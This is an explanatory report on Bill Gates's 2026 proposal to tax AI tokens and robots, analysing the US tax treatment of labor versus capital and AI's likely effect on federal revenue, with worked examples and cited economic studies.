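# Bill Gates's 2026 proposal to tax AI tokens and robots

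## What Gates proposed

In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed taxing AI tokens and robots. Tokens are the units AI companies use to measure and bill for model usage. Gates wanted the tax to slow the replacement of workers by machines and to raise money for retraining and the social safety net. He had already argued for a robot tax in 2017. Taxing tokens as well extends the idea to office work that AI software can take over without a robot.

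Gates proposed the tax on AI tokens and robots in one short passage of *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), an essay of nearly 6,000 words. He argued that the world needs a plan if the good from AI is to outweigh the bad. GeekWire listed the three ideas he offered as a start: the tax, new national and international institutions to govern AI, and what he calls "Human Reserved" work, which society would keep for people even where machines could do it.

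Gates isn't a neutral party. He opened the essay with his years at Microsoft, which is now racing to help corporate customers adopt AI, though he left its board in 2020. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried his interview with the New York Times, he conceded that his wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. He also argued that he knows the industry from the inside and no longer has to look after a company's profits. A tax on tokens would presumably cost Microsoft money, so on this point his old ties would give him a reason to oppose the proposal.

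### The terms

AI models read and write in chunks called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. If an employee gives a model an 8,000-token contract and gets back a 500-token summary, the job uses 8,500 tokens, which cost 8.5 cents at a flat price of $10 per million. AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, according to an op-ed in The American Prospect in favor of taxing tokens.

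Under these taxes, a robot is a physical machine that does work a person could do, such as an arm that packs boxes in a warehouse. A chatbot that answers customers' questions uses tokens for every answer, but it isn't a robot.

A payroll tax is a tax on wages. The main American one, FICA, funds Social Security and Medicare. TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) gives the usual rate as 7.65% of wages from the employee (6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare), matched by the employer. On a salary of $50,000, the employee and employer each pay $3,825, for a total of $7,650.

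Expensing means deducting the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year of purchase. If a company with $500,000 of profit buys a $100,000 robot and expenses it, the company pays tax that year on $400,000. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would pay tax in the first year on $480,000. The total deduction is the same either way, but expensing gives the company its tax saving sooner.

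Gates didn't say whether he had in mind a per-unit tax on tokens, such as 50 cents per million, or a percentage tax, such as 5% of the price. When a million tokens cost $10, both come to 50 cents. If the price falls to $1, the per-unit tax is still 50 cents, now half the price, while the percentage tax falls to 5 cents.

### The argument, claim by claim

Gates headed his passage on the tax "Rebalance how we tax labor and capital", where capital means the equipment and other assets a business uses. Going Concern, an accounting news site, reprints the full passage in its post *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*.

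Gates first argues that as AI pushes workers into different jobs, they will need retraining and other help. They will also work less and pay less income tax, so government revenue will fall "just when the demand for those services is greatest". He writes that the funds will have to come from somewhere. This argument depends on his forecast that people will work less. If displaced workers soon found new jobs at similar pay, the budget shortfall would be small and brief.

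Gates argues that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off the cost of a robot right away. The strength of this incentive also depends on other rules, such as the one that lets employers deduct wages from their profits. Gates makes no separate case for tokens, which a business normally buys as an ongoing service, like electricity, rather than as equipment. Presumably he thinks the same reasoning applies, because a company that replaces a clerk with an AI subscription also stops paying payroll tax on the clerk.

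From these two premises, Gates argues for a tax with two purposes: to make companies replace workers "a little" more slowly, and to help pay for retraining and the social safety net. A tax that only slows the replacement of workers could do some of both, but one heavy enough to stop it would raise little money because few robots and tokens would be left to tax.

Gates says the tax would have to be targeted so that it doesn't hold back "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as making medicine and education cheaper. He doesn't say how to tell a purely beneficial use from one that also puts someone out of work.

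Gates anticipates the objection that the tax is "not optimally efficient in an economic sense". He agrees, but says critics leave out the broader value of work for individuals and society. He adds that AI will speed up innovation so much that society can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". This second argument depends on AI being about as productive as he expects. If the gains are modest, society could afford less inefficiency, but AI would probably also displace fewer people.

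Gates calls the tax "part of a wise response" but "not the whole solution to the threat of AI". However governments raise the money, he wants it to help the people hit hardest, whether they have lost their jobs to machines or only some of their hours or pay, and the places where these losses are concentrated. He wants work on the aid programs to start now, so that they are ready when the need becomes acute.

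### The 2017 version

Gates first made the case for taxing robots in February 2017, in an interview with the business news site Quartz. Delaney, then Quartz's editor in chief, published the transcript as *Bill Gates*. Gates's example was a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax and Social Security tax on that income. If a robot does the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." The robot's owners or makers would pay the tax, according to Fortune (2017).

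Gates already had the same two aims. The tax would fund other kinds of work, and governments should be willing to use it to "slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" while they learned which communities automation was hurting and which programs helped. European Union lawmakers had considered a tax on robot owners to pay for retraining, but they rejected it on February 16, 2017. Critics of Gates's version included Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Gates recalls that most people found it strange.

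The August 2026 essay adds tokens to the proposal and drops the benchmark. In 2017, a listener could estimate the robot tax from what the replaced worker used to pay in taxes. A similar benchmark would be hard to set for tokens. A robot on an assembly line may replace a particular worker, but a million tokens might be spent drafting letters that a secretary used to write or answering a student's algebra questions, and the count would be the same either way.

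Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted a tax on robots that replace workers but was less supportive of one on tokens. He told ABC News that counting tokens measures "effort, not displacement of workers" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*).

Gates has also become more pessimistic about the labor market. In 2017 he expected automation to benefit society overall by freeing people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the 2026 piece, he writes that many jobs "will disappear forever". He now says you can't tell a 55-year-old career construction worker to work in an elder care facility and expect them to find it fulfilling. He still wants to fund retraining, but he plainly expects less of it.

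Gates has also changed his mind about bans. In the Quartz interview he called taxation "certainly a better way to handle it than just banning some elements of it". Alongside the tax, he now recommends Human Reserved, which would in effect ban machines from some jobs, permanently in some cases and for a period of years in others.

### What he has said about the tax since

In interviews around the essay's publication, Gates explained the purpose of the tax more than its design. He told the New York Times that companies replacing workers are responding to market incentives, which may conflict with what is best for society. A "token tax" would make it more expensive to replace people and would help those who lose work. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, he said he wanted a tax change "greater than any in my lifetime", which would have to pass in the most divided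 political climate he has known. That seems at odds with a tax meant to slow things down "a little". He may have been thinking of a much wider shift from taxing work to taxing capital, with the tax on tokens and robots as one part.

He also told Axios that Human Reserved, in "a very extreme form", might initially cover 40% of jobs, and that he couldn't get the figure any higher. That would leave most jobs open to replacement, with the tax as the only means of slowing it.

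Gates added the most detail a month later, in *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), the September 29 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) quotes his central suggestion, which was to define "a unit of labour" and charge for it "the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay", whether a person or a robot does the work. He said companies could pay the tax out of what they save by not employing people.

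This brings back a benchmark, though a lower one than the 2017 version, which also included the worker's income tax. For the $50,000 factory worker, FICA comes to $7,650 if the machine's owner pays both halves and $3,825 if the owner pays only the employer's half. A charge at the FICA rate could therefore replace the lost payroll tax but not the lost income tax, which is the loss the August essay describes.

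The proposal leaves open the hard problem of how to assign wages to a machine. FICA is a percentage of wages, and machines don't earn any. One option is to use the pay of the worker the machine replaced. That works for a factory that replaces a welder with a robot, but not for a start-up that has always used AI and never employed anyone in the role. Gates also didn't explain how many tokens make up a unit of labor.

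In the autumn, Gates told the Financial Times that a world of AI will require changes in tax systems, including "the ability to tax billionaires" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*). Such a tax could serve one purpose of the August proposal, raising money for the safety net, but not the other, because it wouldn't change an employer's choice between a worker and a machine.

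On December 4, Gates wrote to the incoming Congress. *My open letter to Congress about AI* sets out seven steps for lawmakers to take from January, the fourth of which includes tax, retraining and better tracking of job losses. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports that he urged lawmakers to consider changing tax laws to encourage employment over automation. The letter gives more detail than the August essay on what the US government should do, as Fried (2026) observed in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, but its request on tax is looser. Congress could meet that request with a tax on tokens, for which a bill, H.R. 10044, already exists. It could also do so without a token tax, by cutting payroll tax or making companies write off robots more slowly.

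### What he left open

Gates has never named a rate. He came closest with the FICA comparison, which gives a percentage of wages but no tax amount per token or robot.

Gates hasn't said who would pay the taxes. In 2017, his answer for robots was the owner or the maker. Possible payers of a token tax include the company that develops the model, the cloud service that resells access to it, and the business that uses it.

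It is unclear what would count as a robot. Gates raised this problem himself in 2017, when he brought up self-service ordering at a restaurant and asked, "what do you call that?" A touch screen that takes orders does a cashier's work, but few people would call it a robot. The proposed exemptions for medicine and education are just as unclear, because a hospital might use the same model to read scans and to replace its billing clerks.

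A token tax is easy to collect only when a provider bills for tokens. The Michael Dukakis Institute pointed out in a response to the essay that a model running on privately owned hardware may produce no token bill. A company that self-hosts a model, downloading it and running it on its own machines, could therefore escape a tax that relies on invoices.

Gates hasn't said which countries should adopt the tax, or whether they would have to act together. He calls for international institutions to deal with AI in his essay, but mentions no other country in the passage on the tax. Etzioni worried that if the United States taxes American tokens, customers may turn to Chinese models.

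Gates discusses the gaps in Human Reserved more openly than those in the tax proposal. He asks who would decide which jobs to reserve, by what criteria, and how to keep companies from using robots in them anyway, and he says people will have to work out the answers in public. The passage on the tax has no such list of questions.

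## Whether the tax system favors machines over workers

Gates's case for the tax starts from his claim that payroll tax and immediate write-offs for machines encourage employers to choose machines over workers. Oren Etzioni, who rejects most of Gates's remedies, accepts this claim and wrote in GeekWire that he would sign the robot tax tomorrow. Payroll tax does make a worker more expensive than a machine that costs the same as the worker's wages. But the immediate write-off explains less of the tax difference between workers and machines than Gates and Etzioni suggest, because employers also deduct wages immediately.

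### A worker, a robot and an AI bill

Suppose a company can spend $50,000 on a worker's annual wages, a robot or AI use. It pays the 21% federal tax on corporate profits, so each $100 it deducts saves $21. It also owes a 7.65% payroll tax if it hires the worker. The full rate applies because $50,000 is below the cap on earnings that count for Social Security.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets the company deduct the whole price of the robot in the first year. Congress had allowed this before, but only for limited periods. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) recount in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that a 2002 law let companies deduct an extra 30% of the price in the first year, a rule known as bonus depreciation. The share later rose to 50%, then reached 100% in late 2010 and 2011 and again from 2018. It had started to fall when the 2025 law permanently restored it to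 100%. Batchelder (2026) writes in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense* that the largest companies can now immediately deduct the full cost of everything with an expected life of up to 20 years, and of some real estate.

| | Worker | Robot | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or price | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 | $0 |
| Deduction in year one | $53,825 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
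| Saving in corporate tax (21%) | $11,303 | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Cost after tax | $42,522 | $39,500 | $39,500 |

The company deducts the whole cost in year one in all three cases, so the write-off gives the robot no advantage over the worker. The worker costs $3,022 more, which is the payroll tax minus what the company saves by deducting it.

The tax result is the same for the AI bill as for the robot, even though no special rule applies to the bill. Gates's point about write-offs therefore applies to tokens only indirectly, because AI companies can expense the equipment in their data centers, which may lower the prices they charge.

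The table covers a single year, but a robot usually lasts longer. A $50,000 robot that did the job for five years would be cheaper than a $50,000-a-year worker under almost any tax system. Suppose instead that the robot costs $250,000, the same as five years of wages. At an interest rate of 5%, deducting the robot's full cost immediately instead of evenly over five years is worth about $4,800 to the company. Avoiding five years of payroll tax is worth about $13,700, nearly three times as much.

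The worker pays the other $3,825 of payroll tax, plus income tax, which Acemoglu and colleagues put at about 10% on average for the bottom 95% of earners, or $5,000 on $50,000. So the company spends $53,825, the worker takes home $41,175, and the government gets $12,650, or 23.5% of what the company spends. A robot's owners may also pay tax on what it earns for them, and how much they pay depends partly on expensing.

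### How expensing lowers the tax on investment

Suppose the $50,000 robot brings in $55,000 a year later and is then worthless. Its return is 10%, and suppose the company could have earned the same on other investments. Economists call this the normal return, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile.

If the company can deduct the cost only when the money comes in, it has a taxable profit of $5,000 and pays $1,050 in tax. It ends up with $53,950 on an outlay of $50,000. Its return falls from 10% to 7.9%, so the effective tax rate is 21%.

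With expensing, the company saves $10,500 in tax when it buys the robot, so it puts in only $39,500 of its own money. A year later it has nothing left to deduct and pays 21% of the full $55,000, which is $11,550. It keeps $43,450, exactly 10% more than the $39,500 it put in. The effective tax rate on the return is zero. In effect, the government paid for 21% of the robot and collected 21% of the receipts. (This assumes that the company has other profits to deduct the $50,000 from, and that the tax rate doesn't change in between.)

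The exemption covers only the normal return. If the robot brought in $65,000 instead, the company would pay $13,650 in tax, which is $2,100 more than before, or 21% of the extra $10,000. So expensing matters most for a robot that barely pays for itself, since a company would probably buy a highly profitable one anyway.

Defenders of expensing reply that it only gives machines the treatment wages already get, which is true on the company's own tax return. But Batchelder points out that workers then pay tax on those wages, while less than 30% of corporate income is taxed in shareholders' hands, typically at much lower rates than wages. Income from capital is also exempt from payroll tax. If the company pays no tax on the normal return and most shareholders pay none either, much of that return goes untaxed.

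In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) argue against expensing with a larger example. They write that a company that pays $500,000 for a machine can deduct it all at once, while a company that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years has to deduct the pay over ten years. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the second company also spends the money over ten years and deducts each payment when it makes it.

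The example works better if the company borrows to buy the machine, as they suggest it might. Say it pays the lender $50,000 at the start of each year for ten years, at 5% interest. Of the $500,000 it pays, about $405,000 is the price of the machine and $95,000 is interest. At 5%, deducting $405,000 today is worth the same as deducting $50,000 a year for ten years. But the company can usually deduct the $95,000 of interest as well, while the worker's employer has no extra deduction. Batchelder warns that combining the two deductions can turn an investment that loses money before tax into one that makes money after tax. Wamhoff and colleagues want Congress to limit interest deductions sharply.

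### Where the 25% and 5% come from

In the best-known estimate of the overall gap, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the effective tax rate was about 25.5% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax law.

For labor, they measured the difference between what an employer spends on a worker and what that spending is worth to the worker. They combined the 15.3% payroll tax (the employer's and worker's halves together) with the 10% average income tax. They also counted part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance as a tax, because earlier research suggests that workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents. Including the welfare or disability payments that some people lose when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5%.

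The capital figure starts with how much the write-off rules save a company on each type of asset. It uses the average tax rate companies actually paid, which was 17.5% of profits in 2018, rather than the corporate rate written in law. It then adds the tax that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains and that lenders pay on interest, allowing for the many who owe none. In 2018, US households and the nonprofits that serve them held only 37% of corporate shares directly, and most of the rest sat in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. By this method, the tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and then to 5%. More generous write-offs account for about half of the decline.

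MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (October 2026) still gave 25.5% and 5% as today's rates, but both numbers come from the 2020 paper. They are probably still about right, since the 2025 law brought back the same full expensing.

The gap matters because it could lead companies to replace workers for little savings. In the $50,000 example, if a machine could do the job for $52,000 a year, the company would save $1,825 by switching. That is small compared with the $41,175 in take-home pay and $12,650 in tax that would be lost if the worker didn't find another job. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation," which displaces workers but barely lowers the cost of production.

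"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" models an economy in which companies give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. In this model, households would be best off, with tax revenue unchanged, if labor were taxed at 18.22% and capital at 26.65%. Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s (25.5% on labor and 10% on capital) would raise employment by 4.02%. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of a 0.38% increase in consumption.

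They also tested an automation tax, in case Congress couldn't fix the tax rates on labor and capital. With a tax of 10.15%, a company would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. Unlike the tax Gates proposes, this one would apply only to machines doing tasks that people can still do nearly as well. In the model, the tax is unnecessary if labor and capital are taxed at the right rates.

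### What critics dispute

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the tax code has no systematic bias toward machines. He thinks the 5% figure counts delayed tax as a tax cut, because a company that deducts more today deducts less later. Economist Eric Zwick had raised a similar worry in a comment printed with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. Bonus depreciation lowers tax revenue in the years when companies claim it and raises it afterward, so a rate calculated from a few years of tax receipts can be too low. Zwick still thought it fairly uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen.

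In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors expensing, objects that the comparison confuses average and marginal tax rates. The average rate covers all profit from capital, including the exceptional profits that remain taxable under expensing. Watson cites Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's estimate that average taxes on labor were only slightly higher than those on capital in 2018. The marginal rate applies to an investment that just breaks even, and Watson says expensing reduces that rate to zero.

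A company that replaces a worker with a slightly cheaper machine is making a break-even investment, and on Watson's account it pays no tax on the return, a rate even lower than 5%. Watson and Batchelder therefore agree about what expensing does but disagree about whether it is good. Michel thinks it is, because a tax on the normal return is a second tax on wages that someone earned, paid tax on and saved. Batchelder thinks it is a subsidy for the richest households, who own most of the capital.

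Michel also compares the top rates on capital and wages. Corporate profits face a 21% tax, and what is left can face up to 23.8% when it reaches shareholders, for a combined rate of about 40%. The top federal rate on wages is 40.8%. This comparison is a fair reply to the claim that the law taxes all capital lightly, but it has little relevance to a worker earning $50,000, whose tax rate is far lower, or to the many shareholders who owe nothing.

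His strongest objection concerns the payroll tax, which he calls the only significant difference left in a company's choice between a worker and a machine. Economists generally think workers bear nearly all of this tax through lower pay, including the half the employer sends in. If so, the worker paid $50,000 would earn about $53,825 without the employer's tax. The company would spend the same either way, so the tax wouldn't push it toward the robot.

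Employers can't pass the tax on to workers who already earn the minimum wage. And if lower take-home pay leads some people to work less or not at all, employers have to raise wages to attract them, so they bear part of the tax themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a substantial response: when workers keep 1% more of their pay, they supply 0.7% more work. Michel accepts that the tax changes how much people work. Passing the tax on to workers therefore seems likely to shrink the $3,022 gap in the table but not remove it.

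The ideal rates of 18% and 27% are much less certain than the estimate of the gap. They depend on the assumption that savers respond to taxes about as much as workers do. Zwick pointed to a study that found that the supply of capital responds around ten times as much or more. Robert Hall, another economist in the discussion, suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be about 10% rather than 27%. Acemoglu replied that individual firms may respond strongly while the total supply of savings does not, though he called the evidence noisy. Restrepo added that the gains in welfare and employment held up under the assumption of larger responses.

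### What write-offs did to jobs

If tax write-offs led companies to replace people with machines, jobs should have fallen where the write-offs were most generous. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) tested this with confidential Census data on US manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011, which covers the first decade of bonus depreciation.

The rule helped plants most when their equipment had a long deduction schedule, since plants that could already deduct their equipment within a few years gained little from deducting it sooner. Tax rules, rather than each machine's useful life, determine these schedules. The researchers compared the third of plants that stood to gain most with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy began, so any gap that opened later was probably due to the tax change.

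Investment rose 15.8% more at the favored plants than at the others. By 2011 they had 7.8% more capital and 9.5% more employees, relative to the other plants. Jobs for production workers, the people most likely to work alongside the machines, rose by 11.5%, and other jobs by 8.1%.

Curtis and colleagues attribute this mostly to growth. Cheaper equipment lowered production costs, so plants produced more and needed about 10% more of everything, including labor. This effect accounts for 90% of the rise in production jobs. The rest of the rise suggests that the new machines also made production workers more useful.

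Average earnings at the favored plants fell by 2.7% even as employment rose. The researchers attributed the fall to a larger share of employees who were young, less educated, female, Black or Hispanic. They found no gain in productivity.

Garrett, Ohrn and Suarez Serrato's *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* found similar effects across whole local economies. It compared counties whose industries gained more from the write-offs with counties whose industries gained less. Employment rose where investment costs fell most, at a cost of $53,000 per job, and average earnings again didn't rise. Looking at whole counties partly addresses a weakness of the plant study, which is that favored plants may have taken business and workers from their neighbors. It can't rule out that favored counties took jobs from other counties.

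Some evidence points the other way. In a study mentioned in Zwick's comment, Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found that firms that bought more equipment in response to write-offs hired more skilled workers but cut unskilled ones. Curtis and colleagues note that the study looked at computer purchases, which are closer to AI than most factory machinery.

The tax code did encourage companies to buy machines, but in US manufacturing they mostly added workers along with the machines. This counts against the second half of Gates's claim, that the tax code encourages companies to replace people. It's weaker evidence about AI, because a plant that buys a faster press still needs someone to run it, whereas a company that buys an AI system to handle customer calls may need far fewer people to answer them. If AI can do a whole job, lowering its cost could reduce employment.

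The model of Acemoglu and colleagues also implies that cutting taxes on capital creates jobs, but at a high cost. According to the MIT Stone Center, the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01% and cost the government over $162,000 per job. Spending the same amount on cutting labor taxes would have raised employment by 3.56%, at less than $46,000 per job. Garrett and colleagues' estimate for write-offs, $53,000 per job, is close to the figure for labor tax cuts. But their estimate comes from county data and the other two come from a model, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the comparison.

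### Lower payroll taxes or slower write-offs

If the tax code makes workers too expensive compared with machines, Congress could correct that without a new tax on robots or tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists equal tax treatment of labor and capital separately from a robot tax. When critics questioned whether an automation tax was practical, Acemoglu said the government could instead cut payroll taxes and reduce the subsidy to capital.

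A payroll tax cut is the more direct fix. Abolishing the employer's half for the $50,000 worker would close the $3,022 gap with both the robot and the AI bill. If Michel is right that workers bear the tax, most of the benefit would go to them as higher pay instead, which would still reward work. But payroll tax funds Social Security and Medicare, so Congress would have to replace that money.

Slower write-offs would raise money. Batchelder estimates that expensing costs around $2 trillion over ten years, compared with deductions that roughly follow the decline in an asset's value. She would return to such deductions for large businesses. Wamhoff and colleagues describe the same option and a milder one, returning to the rules in effect in 2017. For the $250,000 robot, spreading the deduction over five years would take back about $4,800, roughly a third of what the company saves in payroll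 tax. Slower write-offs would not directly affect the AI bill, and if Curtis and colleagues are right, they could reduce the number of factory jobs.

The Tax Foundation would rather make workers cheaper to hire and retrain. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu proposes raising the cap on what companies can deduct for training. He would also loosen the link between an employer's past layoffs and its unemployment insurance tax. He says this link makes companies wary of hiring people who are changing careers.

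Gates's idea of charging FICA on a machine's work would narrow the tax gap between machines and workers by making machines more expensive. Cutting the payroll tax on workers would also narrow it, and the bias in the tax code is an equally good reason for either change. Gates's tax has the separate advantage of bringing in money for the safety net.

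## Whether AI will shrink tax revenue

Gates also argues that AI will cut government revenue just as more people need help. Etzioni agrees in GeekWire that AI erodes the wages that are taxed to fund the safety net. But the wages workers lose may become profits, which governments also tax. Whether revenue falls depends largely on how much AI adds to the economy and how heavily governments tax the people who gain.

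### How much governments rely on taxing work

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projects in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that the federal government will collect about $5.6 trillion in 2026. Individual income taxes will bring in $2.75 trillion of that and payroll taxes $1.83 trillion. Corporate income taxes will bring in $404 billion, slightly less than customs duties.

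Some individual income tax falls on dividends, rent and business profits rather than work. In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) attribute about a fifth of individual income tax to business and investment income and count the rest, including tax on retirement income, as tax on labor. By that method, about three-quarters of federal revenue came from labor in 2023. The forecast for 2026 is lower, at 72%, mostly because tariffs now bring in more.

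Other rich countries rely less on taxing work than the United States does, though still heavily. Across all levels of government, individual income and social insurance taxes made up 63.9% of US tax revenue in 2023, according to the Tax Foundation. The average for the 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD (2025) was 49.2%. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) gives 46% for Canada and 52.4% for France, based partly on a report by the nonprofit Windfall Trust. It calls these figures income tax, but they probably also include social security contributions.

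The US has no value-added tax, the broad sales tax that most other countries charge at each stage of production. Consumption taxes supply 16.8% of its revenue, compared with an OECD average of 31.3%. A sales tax raises the same amount whether a shopper spends wages or dividends, so it gives a government some protection if income moves from workers to owners. But revenue could still fall, because wealthy owners save a larger share of their income.

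So far, US tax revenue from work is growing. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes each brought in 5% more from October to April than a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Corporate tax receipts, however, fell 24% over the first nine months of the fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The write-offs in the 2025 tax law probably explain much of that drop. Gates predicts the reverse pattern, but the fall in corporate receipts is a bad sign for a government that may need taxes on profits to replace taxes on wages.

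### What happens when wages become profit

Take the $50,000 worker again. The employer spends $53,825, including its payroll tax, and the government gets $12,650 in income and payroll tax. Suppose AI takes over the job, output stays the same, and the whole $53,825 becomes profit for the employer or its AI supplier. (In practice, some of it would pay for electricity, chips and the wages of people who build AI systems.)

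If the companies have nothing to deduct, they pay 21% of this in corporate tax, or $11,303, and the government loses only $1,347. The remaining $42,522 belongs to shareholders. If the companies pay it out immediately to people in the top bracket, who owe 23.8% on dividends, the government collects another $10,120, for a net gain of $8,773.

Usually the government gets much less. A company that spends the money on data center equipment can deduct the full cost immediately. If the company keeps the money, its shares should rise in value, but shareholders owe nothing on that gain until they sell. If they hold the shares until they die, nobody pays income tax on the gain. Many shareholders owe no tax in the first place.

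Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated an average tax rate of 15% on the capital income that AI might generate. They applied a 10% rate to new investments that only just pay for themselves, and a 28% rate to exceptional profits and income from existing assets. The 28% rate combines the 21% corporate tax with a 9% tax on what is left. They assumed an even split between the two categories, which gives an average of 19%, and lowered this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

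At 15%, the government would collect $8,074 on the $53,825, or $4,576 less than when the worker had the job. The companies would need $84,333 of profit, 57% more than the worker cost them, for the government to collect as much as before. AI that does the same job slightly more cheaply wouldn't bring in nearly that much, but AI that lets the company produce far more might.

Revenue would also recover if the worker found another job. At the same tax rates, a job paying $35,000 would bring in $8,855 in tax, nearly twice the shortfall. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell dramatically for many years. It considers this highly unlikely because displaced workers rarely leave the labor market for good.

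Who fills the new jobs hardly matters for tax revenue, as long as somebody does, but it greatly affects the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite research on US areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. Employment there generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered those labor markets, not because the people who had lost their jobs went back to work. A government could therefore have healthy revenue and still face the need for help that Gates predicts.

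### The most that taxes on work could raise

AI might eventually do so much of the work that wages become a small part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a flat tax on wages could raise as that happens:

R / Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

R is the maximum revenue and Y is the economy's output. α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labor's share. ε measures how strongly people's willingness to work responds to after-tax pay.

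The formula comes from a trade-off in which a higher tax rate takes a larger share of wages but leads people to work less. If the government takes a share τ of wages, the amount of work is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. Output is proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)), so it falls by less than work does, because capital does part of the producing. Revenue equals the tax rate times labor's share of output, and it peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labor's share gives the formula. The derivation holds the amount of capital and any consumption tax constant.

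If ε is 0.7, the response Acemoglu and colleagues assumed, and labor gets 60% of income, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / 1.42, or 70%, and the most the tax can raise is 0.6 / 1.42, or 42% of output. If labor gets 30%, revenue peaks at a rate of 1 / 1.21, or 83%, and the maximum is 0.3 / 1.21, or 25% of output. Halving labor's share lowers the maximum by about 40%.

Both ceilings are far above the roughly 13% of GDP that the federal government collects from labor. With the same ε, the ceiling would fall to 13% only if labor's share fell to about 14%. But a government would have trouble raising enough revenue long before that, because few voters would accept an 83% tax on wages. At today's tax rates, halving labor's share would reduce labor-tax revenue by about 6% of GDP.

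The formula gives revenue as a share of output rather than in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood expect that AI that could shrink labor's share this much would also raise output greatly, so total wages could rise or fall. In the example, the maximum revenue in dollars would stay the same if output grew by 70% while labor's share halved.

### What the projections say

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimated in July 2026 that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, or 3.3% of CBO's baseline. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* quotes their finding that the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. The shift toward capital would therefore reduce the gain by roughly $200 billion in 2030, but revenue would still rise. With slow AI growth, revenue would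 barely change, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The $216 billion is about a tenth of the deficit CBO expects for 2030.

An earlier Yale model also included spending. In its most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, federal debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people lose their jobs and the government supports them, the budget still improves, but by less. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimated that AI could take $2.2 trillion off the deficit by 2036 but that its disruption could cancel more than half of the saving, according to Bove's *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (2026).

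CBO forecasts that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much AI would lower the 2056 figure if Congress made no significant policy changes.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 (39 lower) |
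| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth of households | 126 (49 lower) |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth of households | 126 (49 lower) |
| Gains go to capital | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126 (49 lower) |

Debt ends up lower in every scenario, but very little of the improvement comes from taxes, so the result is weaker evidence against Gates than it may seem. Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because benefits for people already retired rise with prices rather than wages. The other 7 come from the effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt.

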